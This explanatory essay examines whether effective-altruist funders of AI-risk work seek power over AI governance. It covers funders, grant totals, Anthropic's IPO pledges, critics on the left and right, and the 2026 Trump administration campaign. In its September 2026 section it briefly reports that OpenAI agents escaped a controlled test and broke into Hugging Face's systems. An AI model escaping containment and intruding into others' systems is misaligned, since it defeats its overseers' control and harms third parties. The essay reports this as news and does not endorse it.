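# Do the funders of AI-risk work want power? Effective altruism, philanthropy and influence over AI governance

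## Who funds work on AI risk, and what are they accused of?

Work on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) includes research on keeping advanced systems under human control, fellowships and courses for the researchers, and advocacy for laws on how companies may build and release such systems. Private donors have paid for much of this work. Most of the largest donors have ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that formed around 2009–2011 and uses evidence and reasoning to find how money and time do the most good. Critics on the political left, on the right and in the AI industry say that these donors want power over the laws, standards, institutions and company rules under which people build and use AI (AI governance), or that their money gives them this power whether they want it or not.

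In September 2026 senior US officials took up the complaint. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, called the movement's ideology "dangerous" (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*).

People on both sides tend to mix up three separate questions: what the funders want, how much influence their money has, and whether anyone should have that influence. These need separate answers because a donor can be sincere and still have too much influence, or spend a fortune seeking power and change nothing.

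### From malaria nets to AI

Effective altruism began with an argument about poverty. In 1972 the Australian philosopher Peter Singer wrote that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. According to an AFP explainer in The Standard, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld quit jobs in finance in 2007 to start GiveWell, which estimates how much good charities do with their money. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income.

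The method leaves the choice of cause open. Its users compare problems by how much good an extra dollar would do, and some began to compare malaria with human extinction. An existential risk is a risk of extinction or of some permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Suppose a grant lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. Counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation (the probability multiplied by the lives at stake). If the future would otherwise hold 100 trillion people, it saves 100 million. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority because so many people may live in it, and its adherents take the second number seriously.

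The first number also matters, though critics often overlook it. Someone who believes that AI might kill everybody within ten years does not need longtermism to worry about it. The probability is the shakier part of the sum. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the European advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object that nobody can observe how often superintelligent machines destroy civilizations, so the figures in such sums are personal judgments collected from experts. They also define longtermism more strongly than many of its adherents would, as the idea that far-future effects should dominate decisions. Much of the later argument depends on which definition a given funder holds.

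Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace concern about AI itself to a different source, a circle of transhumanists, people who look forward to a "post-human" future. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. Its first purpose was to speed up the arrival of AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task, and it turned to the danger only in 2005. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute made the same worries a subject of academic research at Oxford. Funding at this stage was modest and came from a few private donors. The investor Peter Thiel, the lead donor to Yudkowsky's institute, met the founders of the AI company DeepMind through Yudkowsky and became their first investor, so from very early on the same person was funding both AI-risk work and an AI company.

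The two streams met in the 2010s, and Karnofsky's career shows how. GiveWell had an offshoot, GiveWell Labs, which grew into the foundation Open Philanthropy. Campos and Schiff report that Karnofsky built an AI-risk program there from 2016 and that the foundation quickly became the field's main grantmaker. His personal ties ran in the same direction: he once shared a home with Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and he later married Amodei's sister Daniela, who co-founded it. (Amodei says that he is not part of the movement.)

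For some years the grants went mostly to technical research. Campos and Schiff write that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the field moved much of its attention to policy, and Open Philanthropy rapidly increased its grants there. The accusation of seeking power fits this later period far better than the earlier one.

The movement still funds work on poverty, though. In 2026 the same grantmaker raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommended charities from $175 million to $1 billion. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) quotes it as calling the increase a one-off surge. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announces that the grantmaker has also promised shares to pay for mosquito nets. Anyone who thinks the global health work is a front for the AI work has to explain why it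 receives about as much money.

### The funders and how they choose

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest funder of work on AI risk. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and then the software company Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna, who has run the couple's giving since 2011. Forbes India's *Change agents* put Moskovitz's personal fortune at about $11 billion in late 2025, with roughly another $10 billion already in the couple's foundation, Good Ventures. By then they had given away more than $4 billion, with the largest share going to global health. Coefficient now also directs money from other donors. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that they provided more than $200 million of the over $1 billion it directed across all causes in 2025.

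Coefficient finds grantees partly through open calls. In its call on AI governance, copied on Longterm Wiki, it invites short expressions of interest in six subject areas because AI could lead to humanity's permanent disempowerment or extinction. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of this grantmaking writes that the team also considers it part of its job to help create organizations that ought to exist but don't. A typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the staff member who investigated it. The team took 12 days from its first conversation with the Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman to approve $10 million for his institute, which would draw mathematicians into AI safety. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving.

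Coefficient says it is moving quickly because AI powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years. If that is true, it is sensible for two people to commit millions in under a fortnight. Readers who do not share the belief will see, also accurately, very few people controlling a great deal of money.

Jaan Tallinn made his money co-founding Skype, and Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) names him beside Moskovitz as a funder of research into whether advanced systems could threaten humanity. Much of his giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where outside recommenders assess applications and the donors then decide. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has been a recommender three times. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi, 2025), he admits that he could not seriously investigate every promising application, even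 though he worked well beyond the required hours, and that he had to rely on rules of thumb. This arrangement is looser than Coefficient's, with assessments spread among people who do not work for the donor and who each have less time to make them.

The Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark co-founded, is both a funder and an advocate. It runs grant competitions and fellowships, and it published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, and Moskovitz and Tuna gave it $1 million at about the same time. Its endowment came in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, donated tokens then worth several hundred million dollars. Longview Philanthropy, which has no founding fortune, advises wealthy donors on where to give and runs pooled funds for those who would rather let its staff choose.

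The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and closed that November, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt and the fund's staff resigned. It made grants quickly, partly by giving outsiders budgets to distribute. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the exchange, said he had gone into finance to make a fortune he could give away, and for a few years he was effective altruism's most famous example of that idea. In 2024 a court sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud.

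Critics often cite Bankman-Fried's fraud. It shows that someone who talks about doing the most good can commit a very large crime, and that prominent people in effective altruism failed to notice. But it is weak evidence about the other donors. Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook shares and Tallinn's from Skype, and neither man had customers' deposits to misuse. The fraud also does not settle whether Bankman-Fried believed AI was dangerous, since people sometimes steal for causes they believe in.

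Money also comes from smaller and newer sources, including governments. *AI safety funder bulletin* describes one fund, started in 2017 inside the Centre for Effective Altruism, that gives individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000. The UK's AI Security Institute created the Alignment Project, which pays for independent research on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 OpenAI added $7.5 million, which brought the project to more than £27 million (about $34 million), according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

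### How much they give

Coefficient reports that it committed $168 million to AI in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. It reports committing $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Other published totals do not fully match these figures.

| Figure | Period | What it covers | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $330 million | up to 2023 | Open Philanthropy's grants to the AI-risk field | Campos and Schiff |
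| $336 million | 2017–2024 | Open Philanthropy's grants for "AI safety" | An outside count on the forum LessWrong |
| $168 million | 2024 | Technical AI safety, security and field-building | Coefficient Giving |
| $351 million | 2025 | The same | Coefficient Giving |
| Over $1 billion | 2026, expected | The same | Coefficient Giving |
| About $34 million | Total by February 2026 | The Alignment Project, several funders | Business Today |

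The first three rows cannot all measure the same thing. If Open Philanthropy had given $330 million by 2023 and committed another $168 million in 2024, the total at the end of 2024 would be near $500 million, not $336 million. The $336 million comes from an outside count, whose origin Longterm Wiki records, that put AI safety at about 12% of the $2.8 billion the foundation had given since 2017. That count evidently reflects a narrower definition of AI safety or an incomplete list of grants. Loi and colleagues describe the $336 million as money for alignment research and give no dates for it. Because their sentence opens with OpenAI's grants since 2023, a reader could easily think the foundation gave that sum over two years rather than eight.

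In December 2023, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, put effective altruist funding of what she calls the "AI Existential Risk" ecosystem at half a billion dollars. Her figure covers several funders, whereas Campos and Schiff's $330 million came from one foundation, and that alone could account for most of the gap. The term "ecosystem" also covers groups that recruit students or run forums, which a count of research grants would leave out.

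A tally like this can count money twice, because some grantees are themselves grantmakers. Mowshowitz's list has a category for them. If a foundation gives $10 million to such a group and the group passes $9 million on to laboratories, a list of grants adds up to $19 million, although donors gave only $10 million. Commitments are also hard to compare because they can run for years. Coefficient's $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, covers three years, or about $23 million a year, and its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood is running on a $36 million grant, which may be one year's worth of the same money or an earlier award.

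Other errors make the totals too small. The *AI safety funder bulletin* counts only the grants that Coefficient publishes, and its compiler does not know the total of the unpublished ones. Coefficient's annual figures cover technical safety, security and field-building (fellowships, courses and institutes that help a research field grow). They do not list policy, although Coefficient funds AI policy work and recently hired Caleb Watney to lead it in Washington. The best series of numbers may therefore omit the grants at issue in a dispute about power over governance.

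With these cautions, it is possible to estimate Coefficient's share of 2025 funding roughly. Adding the whole Alignment Project, about $34 million, to Coefficient's $351 million gives $385 million, of which Coefficient's share is 91%. This treats the Alignment Project's backers as having provided all their money in that one year, which favours the smaller funders. Even so, the 91% overstates Coefficient's dominance, because the total leaves out Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute, Longview and every small donor. For Coefficient's share to fall to three-quarters, all the other funders together would have needed to give $117 million, more than three times the Alignment Project's entire pool. For it to fall to half, they would have needed to give $351 million.

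So one grantmaker, Coefficient, very probably supplied more than half of the money in 2025, and perhaps much more. About a fifth of what Coefficient directed that year, across all its causes, came from donors other than Good Ventures, so the couple behind Good Ventures may not have supplied all of this money. The total also excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the animal charity Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned after the collapse of FTX not to rely too heavily on any one funder (KSL, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). AI safety still seems to rely heavily on one, either because people in the field did not learn that lesson or because no other funder with comparable money came forward.

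### What Anthropic's listing may add

New philanthropic money may soon come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company sold shares to the public on November 18, 2026 at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Anthropic, its founders and its staff had all promised stock to good causes. Before the listing, Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* reported that Anthropic put the share of its stock set aside for "public good" at roughly 20%.

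The headline numbers combine money that has been transferred with money that may never be. Canelakes (2026) separates the two in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. Her figures use several share prices, so the table below restates them at the $83 issue price.

| Source | Value at $83 a share | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | about $70 billion | Anthropic has put the shares into a company that it wholly owns; no timetable for paying out |
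| Shares pledged by staff | about $20 billion | Many staff cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match of staff pledges | about $46 billion | Up to three shares for each share pledged |
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their stock | about $112 billion | Voluntary and revocable; recipients undecided |

The first three rows come to about $136 billion. The founders' promise is the largest row and the least firm. Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its own filing. The promise's value also changes with the share price. In October, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued it about $32 billion lower, using the last private share price. Within a week of the listing, the shares had slipped below the issue price, according to the Swedish report *Därför leder Anthropics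 IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* (Dagens PS).

Anthropic's actual gifts are small compared with these billions. It promised $50 million to a fund for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter and similar charities. It committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs and $150 million to a fellowship that places early-career workers in nonprofits. Of these gifts, the most clearly related to AI governance is the $40 million it gave in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that advocates AI safeguards.

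No one knows how much of the promised stock will reach work on AI risk. The Associated Press found that the donors had not settled their priorities, and at least one founder plans to give to a government savings program for children. Few Anthropic employees appear to have formal ties to effective altruism. Dagens PS, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that more than 60 current and former employees have taken the movement's 10% pledge, and Anthropic employs about 5,300 people. Surely more employees sympathize with the movement than have taken the pledge, but these numbers do not suggest that it directs the staff's giving.

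Even a small fraction would matter, however. One percent of $136 billion is about $1.4 billion. Coefficient, the largest existing funder, expected to give more than $1 billion in 2026, although that is a year's giving and the $1.4 billion is a one-time stock of wealth. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes. Stan notes that this projection depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. A fall in AI stocks would also reduce the amount, and Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of Moskovitz's and Tallinn's wealth already depends on AI.

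New donors could dilute Coefficient's dominance, and Berger has said he does not expect his organization to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". But Coefficient also says it is enlarging the field now so that organizations will be ready to use the new money. Donors who arrive in 2027 will choose largely among institutes that Coefficient has already selected, enlarged or helped to found, so its judgment may continue to shape the field after its share of funding has fallen.

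### Four charges

People who say that AI-risk funders want power mean at least four different things. Some mean that funders have a hidden motive: they want power for its own sake and use AI risk as a pretext. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, came close to this charge when he accused effective altruism of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the American military into submission.

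To support the charge, a critic would need evidence of conduct that the stated aim cannot explain. This could be private messages in which a funder scoffs at the risk, or a pattern of backing measures that put allies in charge even where, by the funder's own account, those measures make a catastrophe more likely. Lobbying for AI rules does not support the charge, because a sincere person who feared extinction would lobby for them too. Seeking influence is not enough either, and funders admit to doing it. In 2017, for example, Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, and some people in the AI-risk field later accused the foundation of speeding up a dangerous technology. Campos and Schiff, citing Moskovitz, report the defense that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere and that the grant might have increased the foundation's "say" in how OpenAI approached safety.

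The charge of self-interest holds that funders, or companies close to them, gain financially from the rules they support. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and the couple moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. The couple's giving also supports policy advocacy on AI. If the resulting rules cost Anthropic's smaller rivals more than they cost Anthropic, the stake gains value. A critic has to show who holds which investments and that a particular rule would raise their value. The hardest part is showing that a funder favors their financial interest when it conflicts with safety. If a funder backs a rule that would hurt their own investments, that is evidence against the charge.

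Critics who make the charge of doctrine accept that the funders are sincere and see their beliefs as the danger. They argue that if extinction outweighs everything else, then consent, rights and ordinary politics become obstacles, and a sincere believer will want control over other people to prevent the worst. In the philosophical version, Loi and colleagues argue that when even a 1% chance of extinction is multiplied by countless future generations, concern for the human rights of people now alive drops out of the calculation. That is a fair criticism of one way of doing the calculation. To show that it applies to funders, critics would need to identify decisions in which a believer overrode other people's rights or consent, gave the arithmetic as the reason, and went further than a person without the doctrine would have gone. The charge does not fit well with a donor whose fears are for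 the eight billion people now alive.

This charge conflicts with the first, because a funder who is faking his belief in extinction risk cannot also be driven to extremes by it. Critics sometimes make both charges against the same funder at once.

The structural charge is that the movement's strategies and money concentrate power whatever anyone intends. Loi and colleagues give an example. In 2022 an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. They write that this demonstrates "direct institutional influence channels". It does show a channel, but it doesn't show that the channel was used to influence policy. Supporting the charge requires evidence of counterfactual influence, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the funding. The concentration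 of grants is part of that evidence, and the 2025 figures supply some of it. The rest has to come from particular decisions, in this case something Heinrich did on AI that he would not have done with a different fellow or none.

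## Who makes the charge, and why do political opponents share it?

Researchers who study the harm that AI already does made the structural charge years before the Trump administration took an interest. In November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argued in an essay for *Wired* that effective altruist money was steering the field of AI. Gebru had lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict likely sequences of words. She wrote that people who said they were preventing a catastrophe had helped start a race to build these models.

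OpenAI was Gebru's main example. Musk, Thiel and other rich backers committed $1 billion to it in 2015, with the stated aim of building very powerful AI that would benefit everyone. When it released its language model GPT-3 five years later, other companies hurried to build larger ones, and then image generators that could spread stereotypes and disinformation. Donors were also paying for recruitment at elite colleges, she wrote, and the FTX Future Fund was sponsoring a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, with $100,000 in prizes for the best papers. She had not seen prizes that large in any academic discipline. She wrote that research priorities follow funding and that marginalized people were suffering from the results.

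The prizes and campus grants support Gebru's case better than the history of OpenAI does. Google was also building large language models, for ordinary commercial reasons, so the race might well have happened without any effective altruists. Gebru also defined the movement broadly enough to include Musk and Thiel. Both had spoken at its conferences, and Musk had called longtermism a close match for his own philosophy, but speaking at a conference is weak evidence of membership.

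Émile Torres, a philosopher who once worked among existential-risk researchers, takes a harsher view and has joined Gebru in tracing the movement's beliefs back to eugenics. *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) calls the movement a dangerous cult and describes how its leaders behaved around wealth. An organization that MacAskill co-founded bought an Oxfordshire mansion for what Torres puts at $18.5 million. In early 2022 MacAskill also tried to interest Musk in buying Twitter jointly with Bankman-Fried, but the joint purchase never happened. The mansion suggests extravagance more than a wish for power. The Twitter approach is more relevant to power, because the owner of a social network can influence public debate.

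### Investors and the press join in

New critics took up the charge in 2023, after ChatGPT made AI a political subject. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that some companies warning of catastrophe stood to gain from rules that kept rivals out, and *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI advisers in Congress and federal agencies. In November OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Two of the directors who removed him had ties to effective altruism, and Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested in OpenAI, blamed the dismissal on their belief in it. The investors complained that the movement's ideas would slow AI development, whereas Gebru had complained that its money sped it up.

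David Sacks, another venture capitalist, brought this complaint into government as Trump's AI and cryptocurrency czar, and he still advises Trump. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he uses the name "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the organizations linked to effective altruism that push for tougher regulation. According to *What’s the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026), Sacks has argued for several years that companies such as Anthropic talk about safety to obtain rules that will handicap their competitors. He has described the ultimate aim as "a massive power grab by the bureaucratic state and globalist institutions".

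In Sacks's account, Anthropic and international regulators both benefit, but their interests conflict because regulators with real power over AI would also have power over Anthropic. The account makes sense only if Anthropic expects to influence the regulators, or to bear the cost of their rules more easily than smaller firms can. Others on the right have dropped the claim about commercial gain. In May 2026 the Breitbart columnist John Nolte, whom Futrelle quotes, wrote that the movement's "sinister globalist goal" was to frighten free countries into handing over control of AI.

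### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

In February 2026 a dispute over a military contract brought effective altruism into official statements. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Dossier's *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control* reports that Hegseth threatened to cancel a $200 million contract and designate the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth said the designation would stop anyone who does business with the military from dealing with Anthropic.

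Hegseth announced his decision on February 27 in the post that contains the "sanctimonious rhetoric" line. Peacock (2026) copied the post to an online forum for effective altruists the same day, in *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk*. Hegseth also mocked the company's "defective altruism" and said its "true objective" was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", a passage that Flux's *The Hegsethian jihad against Anthropic* emphasizes. Forlini prints some of Hegseth's phrases beside the Pentagon's September slogan without giving their date, so a reader could easily take them for a comment on the later debate about slowing AI down.

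Hegseth openly alleged a hidden motive, but he accused Anthropic, not the people who fund AI-risk work. The word "veto" is also an exaggeration, because a supplier that refuses two uses of its product limits what the buyer can do with that product, and the buyer can go to another supplier. Anthropic answered that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and promised to challenge any designation in court. It also said it had supported American forces on classified networks since June 2024.

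Dossier offers a better argument for suspicion. Shortly before the dispute, Anthropic had loosened its main safety policy, citing commercial competition, and accepted investment from Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. The writer concludes that Anthropic objects only to American military uses. The argument at least uses the right kind of evidence, since it compares the company's conduct with its stated principles. But the company's inconsistency in giving way to commercial pressure and then risking a $200 million contract does not reveal a plan to control the military.

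### September 2026

Several events over the summer had made AI risk hard for politicians to ignore. In July OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation and warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Another Anthropic scientist, Evan Hubinger, put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. On September 12 Amodei called on the industry to "pace" AI development, and Altman and Musk agreed.

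In *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, DataRepublican, who writes under that name, gives an insider's account of how right-wing influencers began looking into funding. Democratic politicians, executives and safety advocates took up Coxon's post, which DataRepublican says had 170 million views, so quickly that influencers suspected a coordinated campaign. One of them, Kevin Bass, looked into who paid for the nonprofits involved, such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do. As others traced more grants, effective altruism kept appearing. It would have done so whether or not anyone had coordinated, because one grantmaker supplies so much of the field's money.

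Futrelle reports that Amodei's remarks caused shares in chip makers and other AI companies to plunge on Monday, September 14, and that Trump began posting about AI "doomers" the same day. Trump called the risk a hoax and wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers. Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) reproduces another post, in which he predicted that the public would soon learn who the critics were "working for".

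The Pentagon's research and engineering office then posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" over a photograph of Trump with a raised fist. Emil Michael, who runs that office, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". In an appearance that Mother Jones quotes, he said that the movement was already spending heavily in Washington, directly and indirectly, and predicted more lobbying. He described "a coordinated campaign to scare people" into irrational choices that would benefit some established companies. By September 17, Gold (2026) had reported in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration had cast effective altruists as the enemy.

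Friendly media widened the attack. The *New York Post* described a "group of woke elitists" who wanted open borders and strict AI regulation. Its second story was about the private life of Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and according to Mother Jones it barely discussed his work.

The following week a memo on the movement began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it for Axios and report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that its author was a Trump political adviser who does not work for the White House. Later reports, including one from AFP, called it a "White House memo", which makes it sound more official than it was. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the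 living". (Some effective altruists work on the welfare of farmed shrimp.) He or she also named Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is Karnofsky's wife, among the people who built the movement's network, and called these ties "The Anthropic knot".

The family ties and the movement's interest in shrimp are both real. The memo also lists abortion, veganism and civil-rights protections for "digital minds", though Curi and Caputo note that its author does not directly connect these to Amodei. Conservative readers learn from a list like this whom to dislike, but they learn very little about whether anyone is seeking control of AI governance.

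### What each camp fears losing

The accusers disagree about what the movement's money endangers.

| Who objects | What they fear losing | Their complaint |
|---|---|---|
| AI ethics researchers and left-wing writers | Attention to the harm AI does now | The money favors speculative dangers and gives the rich a moral excuse |
| Investors in rival AI companies | Open competition | The money buys rules that protect the leading laboratories |
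| The Trump administration | America's lead over China and a strong stock market | The money pays for fear that would slow American companies |
| Populists in both parties | Public control over AI | A few very rich people decide for everyone |

The populist complaint covers the whole industry. On September 15 Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser on the far right, headlined the same forum in Washington to call for stronger action on AI. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Sanders's claim that a handful of the world's richest people had made virtually all the decisions about AI in pursuit of more wealth and power. That claim covers both rich donors who fund AI safety and rich investors who want no regulation. Shyam Sankar, an executive at the defense contractor Palantir, likewise told readers in *The Dangerous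 Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (2026) that the movement's backers agree only that "you should not be in control" of the future.

Gebru blamed the movement for accelerating AI, while the administration blames it for trying to stop AI. Both accusations can be partly right about different years. An *Economist* editorial, reprinted as Hindustan Times' *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea*, observes that effective altruists helped start OpenAI and Anthropic because they thought people who understood the dangers should control the technology. They probably sped up AI development by adding competing laboratories, and many of them now want it slowed.

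Michael's two complaints are harder to reconcile. He attributes the warnings to "death-cult-like philosophies" and also to a campaign that benefits incumbents. Members of a death cult would believe the warnings, which a company profiting from fear need not do. Michael could reply that cynical companies are using sincere believers. He would then need to name the companies, because Amodei's call for a slowdown immediately cost AI investors money. The chief executives of Nvidia and Microsoft, two of the largest incumbents, have responded to public alarm by promoting AI's benefits.

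The critics also disagree about the movement's politics. The *New York Post* calls its members woke, and Forlini cites a 2024 survey of effective altruists in which 70% leaned left. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in the left-wing *New Republic*, that Silicon Valley's elite adopted the philosophy because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. These claims concern different people, since most members of the movement are not rich, and you can't infer much from their politics about what a billionaire finds useful in the same ideas.

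Even when critics on the left and right both dismiss warnings of extinction, they do so for incompatible reasons. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, regards talk of superintelligence as hype based on cult-like belief and notes that SpaceX used the prospect of it to attract investors. On her view, the administration is betting on a fantasy. Trump accepts much of what she rejects. He expects AI to matter more than the Industrial Revolution or the internet, and denies only that it is dangerous. If he is right about its importance, the question of who controls AI becomes more urgent, including when those people are effective altruists.

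Political opponents can share the charge of seeking power probably because it does not require them to agree about AI. A critic needs only to think that a small, rich group has too much say and that somebody else should have it. Most of these critics also interpret the same public record of grants, friendships and jobs. Four years after Gebru wrote about campus grants, *The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard*, published in the conservative student magazine The Harvard Salient, described paid organizers who recruit undergraduates, and graduates who become officials in government AI safety bodies. The record is good evidence that money and contacts are concentrated, but because left and right largely rely on the same record, their agreement is not independent confirmation of motive.

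The accusers also have interests of their own. Forlini notes that the administration fears a slowdown would bring down the stock market. Curi and Caputo quote a Democratic donor who has invested in an AI company and calls the movement's beliefs "crazy" and dangerous. These interests are a reason to ask the accusers for the same evidence one would ask of the funders, though they do not make the accusations false.

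### How the accused reply

Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, accepts some blame for the hostility toward the movement, which his organization supports but does not direct. In Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP report from November, he says the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes" and that its members could explain them better. He also rejects equating effective altruism with AI safety, because global health has for many years received much more of the money.

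Robinson is right about the past, but in 2026 Coefficient Giving's planned spending on AI roughly matched its one-off surge in funding for GiveWell's charities. Unless other global health grants grow as well, his argument will be weaker in 2027.

Other members emphasize that nobody is in charge. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thinks it is good that the movement has no leader or spokesperson, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". This answers the charge of a centrally run conspiracy but not the structural charge, which is about concentrated money and doesn't depend on there being a leader. Hoeijmakers also says that the movement is now large enough to be "really influencing the world". Nadav Brandes, a geneticist whom AFP interviewed at a conference for effective altruists, believes that without the movement's pioneers nobody would take AI risk very seriously today.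 He meant this as praise, but it also implies that they had a very large influence.

Anthropic's leaders deny that they belong to the effective altruism movement. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology", and Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee who helps write the principles for Anthropic's Claude models, said that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". But Torres calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and counts Dario Amodei among the first effective altruists. Scribner cites *Time* magazine, which found that Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep ties to the movement. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic.

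People can decline the effective altruist label and still have friends, relatives and early investors who accept it, so the denials do not refute Anthropic's history with the movement. That history does not make Anthropic an effective altruist organization today, when only a small minority of its employees have taken the movement's giving pledge. To assess the charge of seeking power, it would be more useful to know whether anyone in the movement can direct the company's decisions, and neither the memo's author nor Torres shows that anyone can.

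Coefficient Giving justifies its grants by the danger it sees in AI, and Berger does not expect it to remain so dominant. Its belief in the danger explains why it wants influence, and Berger is only forecasting how much it will have. Neither point addresses a critic's objection to the present concentration of money.

### Did the attacks change public opinion?

Forlini suggests that the campaign may have backfired, since anti-AI feeling seemed to grow after it began. The evidence is a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), the research firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online from September 13 to 15, so some answered before the Pentagon posted its slogan. A single poll taken as the campaign was starting cannot show that the campaign increased anti-AI feeling.

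In the Public First poll, 72% of respondents on the left and 61% on the right rated the risk somewhere between "moderate" and near-certain. Public First classified respondents as left or right by their 2024 presidential vote. The administration was describing a belief as fringe and left-wing when most of its own voters found it at least moderately plausible.

Ipsos, which polls for Reuters, asked the same question before and after the campaign began. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 39% of adults in the poll that ended on September 20 said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. Ipsos questioned 1,277 people in September. If the August sample was about as large, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points, so opinion may not have changed. If it did, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's appeal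 are at least as likely as the campaign to have caused the change. Some 69% of respondents had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

Concern was still high in October, when Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% of respondents to an AP-NORC poll held that view. The attacks evidently did not end the worry, though it might have grown further without them. To measure their effect, a pollster would have to show the Pentagon's posts to some respondents and not to others. Opinion of effective altruism is a separate matter, and Futrelle thinks the vast majority of Americans have never heard of it. Robinson told AFP that people had become curious about the movement and that it was growing again, but he has an obvious interest in seeing it that way.

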